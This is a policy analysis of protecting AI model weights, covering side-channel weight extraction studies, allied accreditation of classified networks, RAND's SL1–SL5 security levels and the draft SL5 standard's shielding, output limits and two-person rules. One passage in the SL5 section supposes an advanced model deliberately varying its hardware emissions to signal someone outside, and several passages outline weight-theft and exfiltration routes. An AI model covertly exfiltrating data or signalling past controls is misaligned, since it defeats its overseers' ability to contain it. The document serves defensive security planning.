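Experiments suggest that 1,000 useful bits a second would be hard to achieve from outside a building. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held a probe directly over a small NVIDIA processor and extracted weights from a two-layer image network. They attacked the chip's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI. Earlier work, including the BarraCUDA attack described in the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), had recovered weights from NVIDIA chips'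 general-purpose circuits.

They then tested a language model with about a billion parameters on an RTX 4090 graphics card. An antenna 1 meter away, behind glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and used 2 million recordings to narrow down the eighth. Without knowing those seven, they estimated that an attacker would have to search up to 44 bits, or about 18 trillion possibilities, for each weight, even with inputs chosen to make the attack easier. The attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every weight, though there would be far fewer to recover if the model were public except for its fine-tuned part.

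Horvath and colleagues conclude that the long-range attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. Less detailed information leaked more easily, and the signal plainly showed how many words or word fragments the model produced.

Power use can also identify a model. *Energon* (2025) recorded distinct power patterns for language models of different sizes on the NVIDIA A40 data-center chip. Similarly, the NSA found in the 1950s that the voltage on a cipher machine's power line varied with the number of rotors moving.

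Other leaks occur inside a shared computer. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that exploits delays when data moves between a graphics processor and the host's memory. Two programs in supposedly isolated partitions exchanged 8,100 bits a second, with 4% errors. Copying two terabytes at that rate would take about 63 years, even without correcting the errors, and the thief would need a cooperating program that could already read the weights. A spy program could also identify a language model without its owner's cooperation. A shielded room does not stop these attacks, but refusing to share processors with other customers does.

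The protected areas used for confidential computing may not solve the problem either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied how language models' memory use leaks information from these areas.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts much of the government approach for its highest level of weight protection. It requires radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and wired-only equipment in rooms that hold protected models or have network access to them.

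Machines that process the weights also need shielded racks that provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This frequency range includes the 2.565-gigahertz signal that Horvath and colleagues recorded. By the open-space formula, 100 dB weakens a signal as much as moving an eavesdropper from 1 meter to 100 kilometers away. The racks would have to let in large amounts of power and cooling without letting signals out, which is a harder version of the heat problem that made Bell's shielded device unworkable.

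The draft's second reason for the racks did not arise with cipher machines. An advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside. Limits on network traffic would not block this channel, and even a slow one could carry a key or a set of instructions.

The SL5 draft leaves open which TEMPEST zone its rooms should meet and whether the racks need the full 100 dB. It also lets a company's own security chief approve the site, so an ally would have no government TEMPEST certificate to rely on.

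## Accrediting computer systems and linking networks

Accreditation covers a whole computer system, including its software, staff, rooms and connections, while an approved encryptor or a TEMPEST certificate addresses one weakness. Under an older NIST definition in Howard's *Glossary*, a senior official decides whether to accredit a system, so an accredited system can have known flaws if that official has accepted them.

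That official works for one government. If an Australian officer accepts a risk on a network that holds British reports, Britain shares the consequences. Britain therefore has reason to ask how the officer decided and on what evidence.

### From a new system to a live link

Suppose the Australian Department of Defence builds a planning system for SECRET material and wants to link it to a British one. Australia's Information Security Manual has six steps for the system itself: define, design, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. In a September 2024 audit, the Australian National Audit Office listed who was responsible for each part of the work under the department's July 2020 rules, which the department updated in May 2024. The table uses those roles and adds the steps for linking the two systems.

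| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sensitivity | Estimate the harm if the information leaked or the system failed | System owner, in the part of Defence that needs the system |
| Choose controls | Select safeguards and write the security documents | System owner, with advice from a security assessor |
| Test | Check that the safeguards exist and work, and rate the remaining risk | Security assessor, from a central cyber branch |
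| Recommend | Endorse the rating and propose full or provisional approval, with conditions and an end date | Assessment authority, usually the chief information security officer |
| Accept the risk | Approve the system for use | Authorizing officer, whose rank depends on the risk |
| Connect | Agree on permitted traffic and each side's duties | The responsible authorities in both countries |
| Monitor | Watch for incidents, new threats, design changes and expiry | System owner, with the other side watching its own end |
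| Disconnect | Close the link if the risk becomes unacceptable | Either country |

The authorizing officer can be anyone from a major, or a civilian manager of similar rank, to a three-star officer. Suppose the planning system depends on a server whose manufacturer no longer fixes security flaws. The owner isolates the server, but the assessor rates the remaining risk as significant. A senior officer then grants a provisional authorization, which approves the system for six months on condition that the owner replaces the server. This allows the system to be used, but the condition has little effect unless somebody checks after six months that the server has been replaced.

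The owner and the authorizing officer must be independent of each other, but both work in the part of Defence that wants the system. This makes sense because people there can best weigh the harm from a late system against the harm from an insecure one. However, it also gives the decision to someone with a motive to approve the system. The assessor is supposed to balance that motive, but assessors advise owners throughout development and can end up examining designs that follow their own advice. The Australian Signals Directorate, rather than the department, authorizes TOP SECRET systems.

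A link adds risks that neither country examined when it approved its own system. An intruder in the British network might reach the Australian one, and an Australian user might send Britain information it should not have. The UK government's *Accreditation Strategy* (2009), written for joint arms programs among six European countries, required a separate statement of security requirements for every interconnected system. Such a document typically covers which services may cross the link, who looks after the encryptors, how fast each side must report an incident and who may disconnect the link. If the two countries run a single system together, under Australia's manual they decide by formal agreement who authorizes it.

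Disconnecting is technically easy, but commanders who have come to rely on a link will resist losing it, so a rule requiring disconnection helps. Australian Defence's old security manual had such a rule for the department's own systems. If a system's owner missed the deadline for meeting the conditions of a provisional authorization, officials had to withdraw the authorization and close the system. The principles-based framework that replaced the manual in July 2018 dropped this rule, along with annual reviews of approved systems and mandatory training for authorizing officers.

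### What the Australian auditors found

Between September 2020 and September 2021, Australian Defence took an average of 285 days to process an authorization. Such a delay can hold up a link with an ally's network. It also weakens the approval, since the software and the threats can change a good deal in nine months.

The department's central register was also incomplete and partly wrong. In June 2024 it held only 5% of the systems that needed authorization, and in August 47% of the registered systems were listed as either "Expired" or "No accreditation". Many of the missing systems may have had valid approvals, but the department could not have provided a reliable list of its approved systems.

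The auditors then examined five systems closely. For all five, the owners had not given the assessors mandatory security documents, and the department could not show that anyone had reviewed the documents or tested the controls. Colleagues who checked the assessors' work had missed the absent documents and errors in the risk assessments. Five systems are too few to estimate how common these failures were across the department, but finding the same failures in every one suggests that they were not rare.

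Incomplete and inconsistent rules were part of the problem. The department listed the key authorization roles for 14 services and groups in 2018 but did not define them for 13 of the 14 until May 2024. A framework meant to make approvals consistent had been in draft since December 2015. The army, navy and air force had their own instructions, some of which allowed exemptions that the national policy did not permit. Spending by the cyber branch rose by 234% between 2020–21 and 2022–23, so a lack of money was not obviously the constraint. The number of contractors there rose by 72% and the number of public servants and military staff by 3%.

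Senior people heard little of this. In September 2019 the defense minister asked for a figure on the reduction in unapproved systems, but the department did not supply one. Its reports gave a more optimistic account than its internal documents. The department agreed to all eight of the auditors' recommendations.

Provisional approvals had already caused a political dispute. In June 2021 two members of parliament asked the auditor-general to look into them after officials gave evidence about an army battle management system made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The Australian National Audit Office's *The use of Provisional ICT Accreditation within Defence* includes their letter. Monitoring has also had failures. iTnews' *Defence automates IT access removal for ex-employees* reports that auditors found the department had broken its own rules by not removing 1,451 users' access to the Defence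 network. The department has since automated the removal.

The 2024 audit left out TOP SECRET systems, so it provides no evidence about the networks that carry the most sensitive allied intelligence. The auditors consulted the Australian Signals Directorate about how much technical detail to publish. For systems at SECRET and below, an ally would be unwise to treat an Australian authorization as proof that anyone had tested the controls.

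### Which countries share a catalogue

Among the Five Eyes, only assessors in the United States and Canada work from the same list of controls, which makes their results the easiest to compare.

| Country | Rulebook | Relation to the NIST catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST SP 800-53, applied through the Risk Management Framework | The original |
| Canada | ITSP.10.033, successor to the catalogue in ITSG-33 | Adapted copy with matching control numbers |
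| Australia | Information Security Manual | Separate list, needs translation |
| New Zealand | New Zealand Information Security Manual | Separate list, similar in form to Australia's |
| United Kingdom | Secure by Design principles, with separate standards for suppliers | No single equivalent |

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and the Risk Management Framework is the procedure for using it. American agencies prepare, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system and monitor it. Australia follows nearly the same sequence, apart from the preparation, so the two countries differ much more in their lists of controls than in their procedures. The Pentagon announced a replacement for the framework in September 2025, with more automation and continuous monitoring. A new American procedure need not affect Canada much, since the catalogue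 is a separate document.

Canada has deliberately copied the NIST catalogue. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *IT security risk management* (2012), better known as ITSG-33, contained a list of controls and ready-made selections for PROTECTED B and SECRET systems. The Centre's *Security and privacy controls and assurance activities catalogue* (2026) replaced the list on March 31, 2026, and moved Canada from the fourth revision of the NIST catalogue to the fifth. Canadian security staff can now apply overlays from the American Committee on National Security Systems to their classified systems. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adjusted for a particular use, such as a satellite or a link between networks.

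This takes care, even in how the controls are numbered. Canada adds some controls of its own, which it used to number from 100 upward. NIST's additions to some controls were getting close to 100, so the same number might soon have meant different things in Canada and the United States. Canada now numbers its additions from 400.

Canada also reuses American rules for companies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Protecting specified information in non-Government of Canada systems and organizations* adapts the NIST standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, with no substantial technical changes. However, part of the Canadian set has not been updated to the new edition. The Centre's *Suggested organizational security and privacy control and activity profile* (2026) replaces the old selection for PROTECTED B, but the new series lists no successor to the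 one for SECRET.

The draft SL5 standard for model weights cites NIST's catalogue, so Canada could adopt it with less work than Australia or New Zealand. For example, the rule that two people must act together to carry out a sensitive command is control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, and a Canadian assessor should find it under the same number. An Australian assessor has to search the Information Security Manual for equivalent requirements, and may find several that each cover part of the rule, or one that covers administrators but not ordinary users. Somebody has to draw up a table of matches and revise it whenever either list changes.

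Two organizations can use the same numbered control and still have different levels of protection, because many NIST controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires a computer to lock itself after a period of inactivity. An American agency might set that period to five minutes and a Canadian agency to thirty, and both would comply. Two governments that want equal protection also have to agree on these values, which an overlay can specify.

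### Britain gives up accreditation

Britain's Ministry of Defence has moved furthest from the traditional model. According to Think Digital Partners' *How is the Ministry of Defence embracing Secure by Design* (2024), an internal audit in 2019 found that "ministers could not be assured that critical systems were adequately secure". The ministry blamed the method rather than individual assessors. It began work on a replacement, Secure by Design, in 2020, ran trials in 2021 and 2022, and put it into effect on July 28, 2023.

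The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2023) confirmed that "Accreditation is stopping". Project teams now assess their own security throughout the life of a system, and the senior official responsible for the project owns the risk. A separate group of specialists reviews projects at key stages. Teams must also provide evidence about cybersecurity when they ask the ministry's committees to approve their spending and requirements, which gives them a practical reason to do the work. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) extended the approach to weapons and vehicles as well as office networks.

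The case for the change is that an accreditation describes a system on one day. A team could leave security until the end, collect documents for the accreditor and then alter the system the following month. Approvals that need periodic renewal can also lapse, as in the Australian register, with nearly half its entries expired or unaccredited. The drawback is that a project team under pressure to deliver is now the main judge of its own work. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025) reported significant progress after two years, but an independent audit like the Australian one would be better evidence than the ministry's own account.

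Outside the ministry, the UK government has a version of Secure by Design for all departments. The government warns that Secure by Design is "not an assurance process". Teams submit a self-assessment when they seek approval for digital spending.

Contractors can no longer get accreditation for their systems either, and the Ministry of Defence has withdrawn its *Industry accreditation request form*. Logiq's *DART Accreditation and What MOD Assurance Looks Like in 2026* reports that suppliers have not had to register their systems with the ministry since May 2025. Logiq sells a collaboration service that once had the ministry's accreditation, so it has an interest in how buyers see the change, but its account is consistent with the official notices. Logiq adds that when independent assessors examine a project, they point out risks and leave the decision to the project's owner.

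Suppliers can instead obtain a Defence Cyber Certification, which has four levels. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), a supplier may use a certificate at the right level as evidence that it has applied the controls in its contract. The certificate covers the company's general resilience and is not an approval of any particular system.

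Britain's 2020 guidance required an accredited system for foreign classified material, but the ministry ended accreditation for new projects three years later. It may have kept some form of approval for systems that hold allied secrets. Even if it did not, Britain can still meet its obligations, because the 1961 agreement with the United States concerns how information is protected, not how that protection is documented. But an American official who used to ask for a certificate now has to judge a file of evidence, and may reasonably ask for more than before.

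### The Common Criteria as a test of mutual recognition

Much of this translation would be unnecessary if governments accepted each other's assessments. They have tried this for a narrower task, evaluating individual products such as firewalls and encrypted drives.

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense graded the security of computer products under its "Orange Book". Canada later wrote its own criteria, and Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands combined theirs. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to all these governments could face three different evaluations. The governments merged the schemes into the Common Criteria in the mid-1990s. The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's certificates, and Australia and New Zealand joined a year later.

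The criteria include seven packages of checks, called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. At the lower levels, an evaluator mostly reads documents and runs tests. Near the top, the manufacturer must supply mathematical descriptions of the design. Common Criteria India explains that a higher level means evaluators have checked the manufacturer's claims more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. An EAL 5 product with modest claims may protect less than an EAL 2 product with ambitious ones.

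The present recognition arrangement took effect on September 8, 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI, lists its coverage as certificates up to EAL 2, checks on how manufacturers fix flaws, and certificates based on a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile sets requirements for one type of product and is written jointly by experts from several countries. The previous arrangement, from May 2000, covered certificates up to EAL 4, so the change reduced the depth of evaluation that members accept from one another.

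They had some good reasons. Two competent laboratories that run the same simple tests should get the same result. At higher levels, an evaluator studies the source code and tries to break the product, and success depends on the evaluator's skill, time and knowledge of attacks. Intelligence agencies keep some of that knowledge secret, so a commercial laboratory abroad may never have heard of the attack that matters most. A manufacturer may also refuse to show its source code to a foreign laboratory.

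The collaborative profiles are meant to avoid the problem by making the tests so specific that less depends on the evaluator. The working groups revise the profiles in public, one test at a time. The Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* lists proposed changes to individual tests for drive encryption, with comments open until December 8, 2025. This process is slow and suits common products with many buyers much better than a device that only a few governments need.

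The arrangement lets a member government decline to recognize a certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Australia's rules for encryption products make a similar distinction between PROTECTED and SECRET information.

Within these limits, recognition has been popular. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts certificates but does not issue them. Britain has also been a consuming participant since it closed its own certification scheme in 2019. A country can save the cost of evaluators this way, but it then has fewer people who can judge whether to trust a foreign certificate.

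The Common Criteria are therefore weak evidence that allies would accept each other's approvals for their most sensitive systems. A product is easier to assess than a system because it is the same everywhere, while a system's security depends on its building, staff and connections. Even for products, each ally still assessed the hard cases itself.

### Networks that the allies share

The five countries often build a shared network rather than decide whose system is good enough. Each country keeps its own national network and approves its own part of the shared one.

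The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Information Sharing (MNIS) Operational Systems Requirements Management Process* (2010) describes several such networks. Participating countries jointly developed, managed and funded Griffin, a permanent arrangement for exchanging information between their SECRET networks. CENTRIXS was a family of networks, each running at a single classification level, on which American and coalition forces shared operational and intelligence information. The United States planned to merge both into later systems, so these descriptions may no longer apply.

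An ally that wanted to extend one of these networks had to send its request through a sponsoring American military command. The Joint Staff collected requests twice a year, or sooner if they were urgent, and ranked those in direct support of current combat operations first, so an ally with an accredited system and an approved encryptor could still have to wait. The Defense Information Systems Agency then worked out the cost and compared it with the available money. A local American commander could make small additions of workstations without waiting in this queue, but had to pay for them and arrange the safeguards.

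More is public about the Combined Federated Battle Laboratories Network (CFBLNet), which is used for experiments. Its core members are the United States, NATO and the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, the five-nation body that also coordinates message formats. An older, undated CFBLNet guide describes an unclassified backbone that connects laboratories in the member countries. Separate enclaves at various classification levels run across it, some permanent and some lasting only for a trial. Control centers in the United States, Australia and Europe manage the traffic. The network is not used for live operations, so a mistake there should do less harm than one on Griffin.

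Each country is responsible for its own equipment and works with its own accreditor to apply the common security procedures. Members must report activity that breaks the network's rules. A country outside the core group can join as a guest if a member sponsors it, but deciding who will sign the agreement and coordinating it can take up to a year. Most of that time is presumably spent on legal and administrative work rather than engineering.

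The Multinational Security Accreditation Board appears to be the committee where national accreditors combine their separate approvals for networks of this kind, but its current status and powers are uncertain. The main text of the CFBLNet guide does not mention it and refers only to each participant's national accreditor, which suggests that any joint board endorses national decisions rather than replacing them.

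The European strategy of 2009 shows more clearly how a joint board can work. If a system holds only one country's classified information, that country's authority is the sole accreditor, even if the system extends into other countries, though it normally invites those countries onto a panel. If the system holds information that belongs to several countries, each sends a member of its national authority to a panel. The rule thus gives a seat to every government that owns information on the system. The owner of model weights would usually be a company, and neither kind of panel has a seat for companies.

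### Moving data between security domains

A shared network is of little use if staff have to retype everything from their national network. Cross-domain solutions are devices that connect two networks with different security rules and control what passes between them. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires American officials to authorize them under the Risk Management Framework.

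Domains differ by who may read their contents as well as by how secret the contents are, so the two networks may have the same classification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction gives the example of connecting a CENTRIXS network to SIPRNET, the main American network for SECRET data. Both carry SECRET material, but SIPRNET also holds documents that no foreign government may see.

Suppose an American analyst sends a SECRET report from SIPRNET to the shared network. A typical device, often called a guard, would handle it roughly as follows:

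1. It checks that the analyst may send files in this direction.
2. It reads the marking. A report releasable to all five countries can continue, while one marked NOFORN stops.
3. It searches the text for words or markings that contradict the label.
4. It converts the file to a simpler format, which removes hidden text, earlier versions and malicious code.
5. It passes doubtful files to a human reviewer, records the transfer and sends the clean copy.

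The guard depends on the analyst to mark the report correctly. If a paragraph from a NOFORN source goes into a report marked for release, and contains none of the words the guard screens for, the guard will probably let it through. Traffic in the other direction is less likely to leak information but more likely to carry malicious code. If a link only needs to carry data one way, engineers can use a data diode, which has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so it physically cannot send anything back.

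Guards work well for short documents in known formats. They would suit the questions put to an AI model and its answers, which are mostly text, but not its weights. No filter can search two terabytes of learned numbers for a forbidden capability or a hidden instruction. At most, a guard could use a digital signature to check that the file matches a version both governments have already approved, so the weights would have to be inspected before the transfer.

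The allies also want to rely less on the boundary between networks and more on labels that travel with the data. A military communications director named Minks urged officials and companies to learn Allied Communications Publication 240, which contains data-sharing policies for NATO and the Five Eyes, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in the field. Common labels would help every guard handle the same file in the same way, but they would not prevent or correct an author's choice of the wrong label.

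### Top-secret clouds

Intelligence agencies have meanwhile been moving their data from separate machines to large shared data centers. The CIA signed a ten-year contract with Amazon Web Services in 2013, reportedly for $600 million. In 2021 the British press reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had signed a contract with the same company, which outsiders valued at between £500 million and £1 billion over a decade. In July 2024 Australia announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over ten years on an Amazon cloud for top-secret data, to be used by its intelligence agencies and military. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first two come from press reports and the third is a government commitment.

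Using the same supplier makes it easier for the three countries to run the same software and describe their controls in the same terms. Each cloud is still under its own country's authority, and data moving between them has to satisfy the release rules, so a shared supplier does not by itself let an analyst in Canberra open a file stored in Virginia. A flaw in the supplier's software could also affect all three clouds at once.

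Clouds can shorten accreditation because an agency that adds an application, such as an AI model, can rely on an authority's earlier approval of the buildings, power supply, guards and machines, and seek a decision only on what it adds. The agency's assessor would still have to examine the software that runs the model, the people who can copy its weights and every connection out of the cloud. In Australia, the final decision would be made by the Australian Signals Directorate, which also entered the partnership with Amazon.

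## Security levels for model weights

Governments have long had a set of requirements for accrediting classified networks. The nearest equivalent for model weights is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND (2024). By then, several AI developers had promised to match their security to the risks of their models, but without concrete plans for doing so. RAND wanted companies and officials to have common terms for discussing how much protection a set of safeguards provides.

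The scale covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not other dangers, such as tampering with a model or misusing it through its ordinary interface.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts possible attackers into five classes and lists 38 ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, which range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An attack made the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of real cases that were not public.

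### Five attackers and five levels

The researchers defined each class of attacker by the people, time and money available for one operation, and later matched each class with one security level. The resources in the table come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study that reprints the 2024 definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main safeguards added |
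|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | No direct reading of weights, two-person approval of sensitive code, insider-threat program |
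| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Physically separate machines, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Fully isolated network or sealed devices, strict limits on suppliers, protection equivalent to American top-secret rules |

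Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. RAND says a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

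A research company's working habits change most noticeably at SL3, where even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly. Under RAND's framework, they can instead use functions that the security team has checked, run any code in an environment that releases very little output, or work in a sealed room with no network connection. Checking the functions is difficult because an engineer could extract the weights through a function that returns only one weight at a time by calling it a trillion times.

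At SL4, the company no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It needs a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions, and at least ten of them need hands-on experience of state-level hacking. RAND also calls for several independent layers of defense, each expected to hold even if all the others fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number doubles at each level, which suggests a rule of thumb rather than a measured requirement.

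The benchmarks rely on American rules, which would matter to an ally. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, or an equivalent, and SL4 includes controls comparable to the strictest set in FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. Canada has already adapted the contractor rules, but the other three partners would have to work out what counts as equivalent.

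RAND's list of settings that need protection includes copies that a separate organization runs on its own premises. Yet at SL4, RAND asks for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines. A government that wanted to host an SL4 model would have to somehow become part of the developer's protected setup or negotiate an exception.

### How the experts judged feasibility

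RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Six others worked on information security for national security agencies, and the rest were other security specialists and independent AI experts.

*Securing AI Model Weights* scores each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other attacks to steal them.

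A low score can therefore still mean a serious risk if the attacker tries many times. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

RAND showed the experts draft scores, revised them and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The published figures are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so an expert's silence about a score is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

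The researchers normally placed a safeguard against a particular attack in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. They adjusted the results for other considerations, such as how safeguards work together. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker attacker classes but higher for at least one of the two state-level classes, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders could reasonably ignore them.

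The experts largely agreed about SL1, SL2 and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about spying through stray signals, large stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against anyone, but others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies.

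RAND expects that the benchmarks "will likely require corrections and adjustments over time" and does not offer them as a complete standard or a basis for compliance checks. Defenses specific to AI were changing quickly, and the most capable attackers keep their methods secret. The levels are also based on judgment rather than trials in which a skilled team attacks systems built to each level. They are less reliable at SL4 and SL5, which governments would care about most, than at the lowest levels, where there is plenty of experience to draw on. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

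### From a level to a draft standard

Two years later, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set specific requirements for part of the top level. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded a year earlier. Its members include AI company decision-makers, data center operators, chip providers and government representatives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

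The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue, and contains 43 controls in 10 families. It reprints NIST's wording and adds values and guidance for SL5. One control, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes from a companion NIST publication. The largest families are communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chain, with nine.

These 43 controls are far from a complete list. They cover measures that take years to prepare, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly put up a shielded building, and it has to request security features in a chip before the design goes to the factory. Later versions will add most of the ordinary safeguards by building on Impact Level 6, the US military's requirements for cloud systems that hold SECRET data.

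NIST is writing its own overlays for AI systems. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organization has already applied the catalogue's moderate set of controls, which is well short of the security envisioned for SL5.

The SL5 draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a developer might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet. Its research network would have no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", separate zones that run only tested and digitally signed code. Researchers, and AI systems that write their own experiments, would do most of their work outside the enclaves.

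Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange updates constantly. The paper lists multi-site training as an unsolved problem.

The draft identifies several places where a company may need a government:

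- **Vetting.** Staff would fill in a private version of the form that Americans complete for a security clearance, but the company could check it only against sources open to private employers. The authors doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service. They suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.
- **Encryption devices.** The draft requires good commercial devices but would prefer NSA-certified ones if the government cooperates.
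- **Chips.** The US government's Trusted Foundry program could supply some components, but it is open only to companies working on government contracts.

The draft also leaves open how to screen people who are not American citizens or who work in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The five governments solved a similar problem by recognizing one another's clearances, but an American company cannot simply join that arrangement. The draft also does not settle whether a company's approval of its own facilities provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

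### A limit on what can leave

One of the draft's controls, SC-7(10), is meant to keep the weights in even after every other defense has failed. It does so by making the enclave's outgoing connection physically slow. The two-terabyte model used in earlier examples contains 16 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy it is easy to calculate:

At 10 gigabits a second: 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

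At 1 megabit a second: 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

A thief using the fast connection could finish before anyone reads the first alert, while one using the slow connection has to go unnoticed for six months. The limit has to be in the hardware, for example in a cable or network card that cannot send data any faster, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit.

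People can still use the model normally over the slow connection because its answers are tiny compared with its weights. A page of 3,000 characters takes about a fortieth of a second to send. Incoming traffic does not need the same limit, so researchers can still send in large amounts of data.

But a thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight stored in four bits, which would cut this one to a quarter of its size and the copying time to about 46 days. Some models consist of many specialized parts, and a quarter of their weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, the two reductions would cut the copying time to less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises security teams to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

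RAND's example limits are much stricter than one megabit a second. The table applies them to the full two terabytes, without that safety margin.

| Level | Example of a limit | What it covers | Allowance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Under 1% of the weights' size a year | Environments where staff run their own code | Under 20 gigabytes |
| SL4 | 5% of the weights' size a year | All continuous connections to the outside | 100 gigabytes |
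| SL5 | 50 gigabytes a month | Everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper | 600 gigabytes |

The allowance grows as the level rises, partly because the limits cover different things. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and a disk used to carry data out may hold no more than about a hundredth of the weights. Even so, at 600 gigabytes a year, someone could copy out the whole model in 40 months, or a four-bit version in ten, if the reviewers failed to notice.

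The SL3 figures are also inconsistent for a model of this size. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher and, as an example, a maximum of 50 accounts. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, 30 times the 1% limit. The combined quotas would match that limit only for a model of about 60 terabytes. A security team should treat such numbers as illustrations and calculate its own.

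The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. An allowance of 100 gigabytes a year comes to about 3,200 characters, or roughly one page of text, per second for all users combined. That is far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users, but it would let more than 3,000 government analysts each receive a page an hour. An output limit would therefore interfere much less with an allied government's own use of a model than with a commercial service.

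The SL5 draft leaves the numerical limit to the developer but suggests ways to stay under it, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave the enclave. The enclave could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

### Two people and two encryptors

Output limits do not apply to someone who has permission to move the weights on a disk. Control AC-3(2), the two-person rule, covers this case. If an engineer needs to take a copy to a second data center, a colleague checks the request, and then each of them enters one of the two parts of the decryption key. Both parts are needed for decryption. At least one of the two people must be a "custodian", the highest of the draft's five grades of staff vetting.

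The draft also accepts software approval instead of a divided key. This is easier to set up but works only if nobody can alter or bypass the software. RAND's SL3 benchmark warns of such bypasses, for example a command that lets a programmer force a change through. A hacker who has taken over two employees' computers could also make a request from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the most sensitive code take effect, so that a real employee can object. Neither a divided key nor software approval stops two insiders who work together, although rotating the pairs makes this harder.

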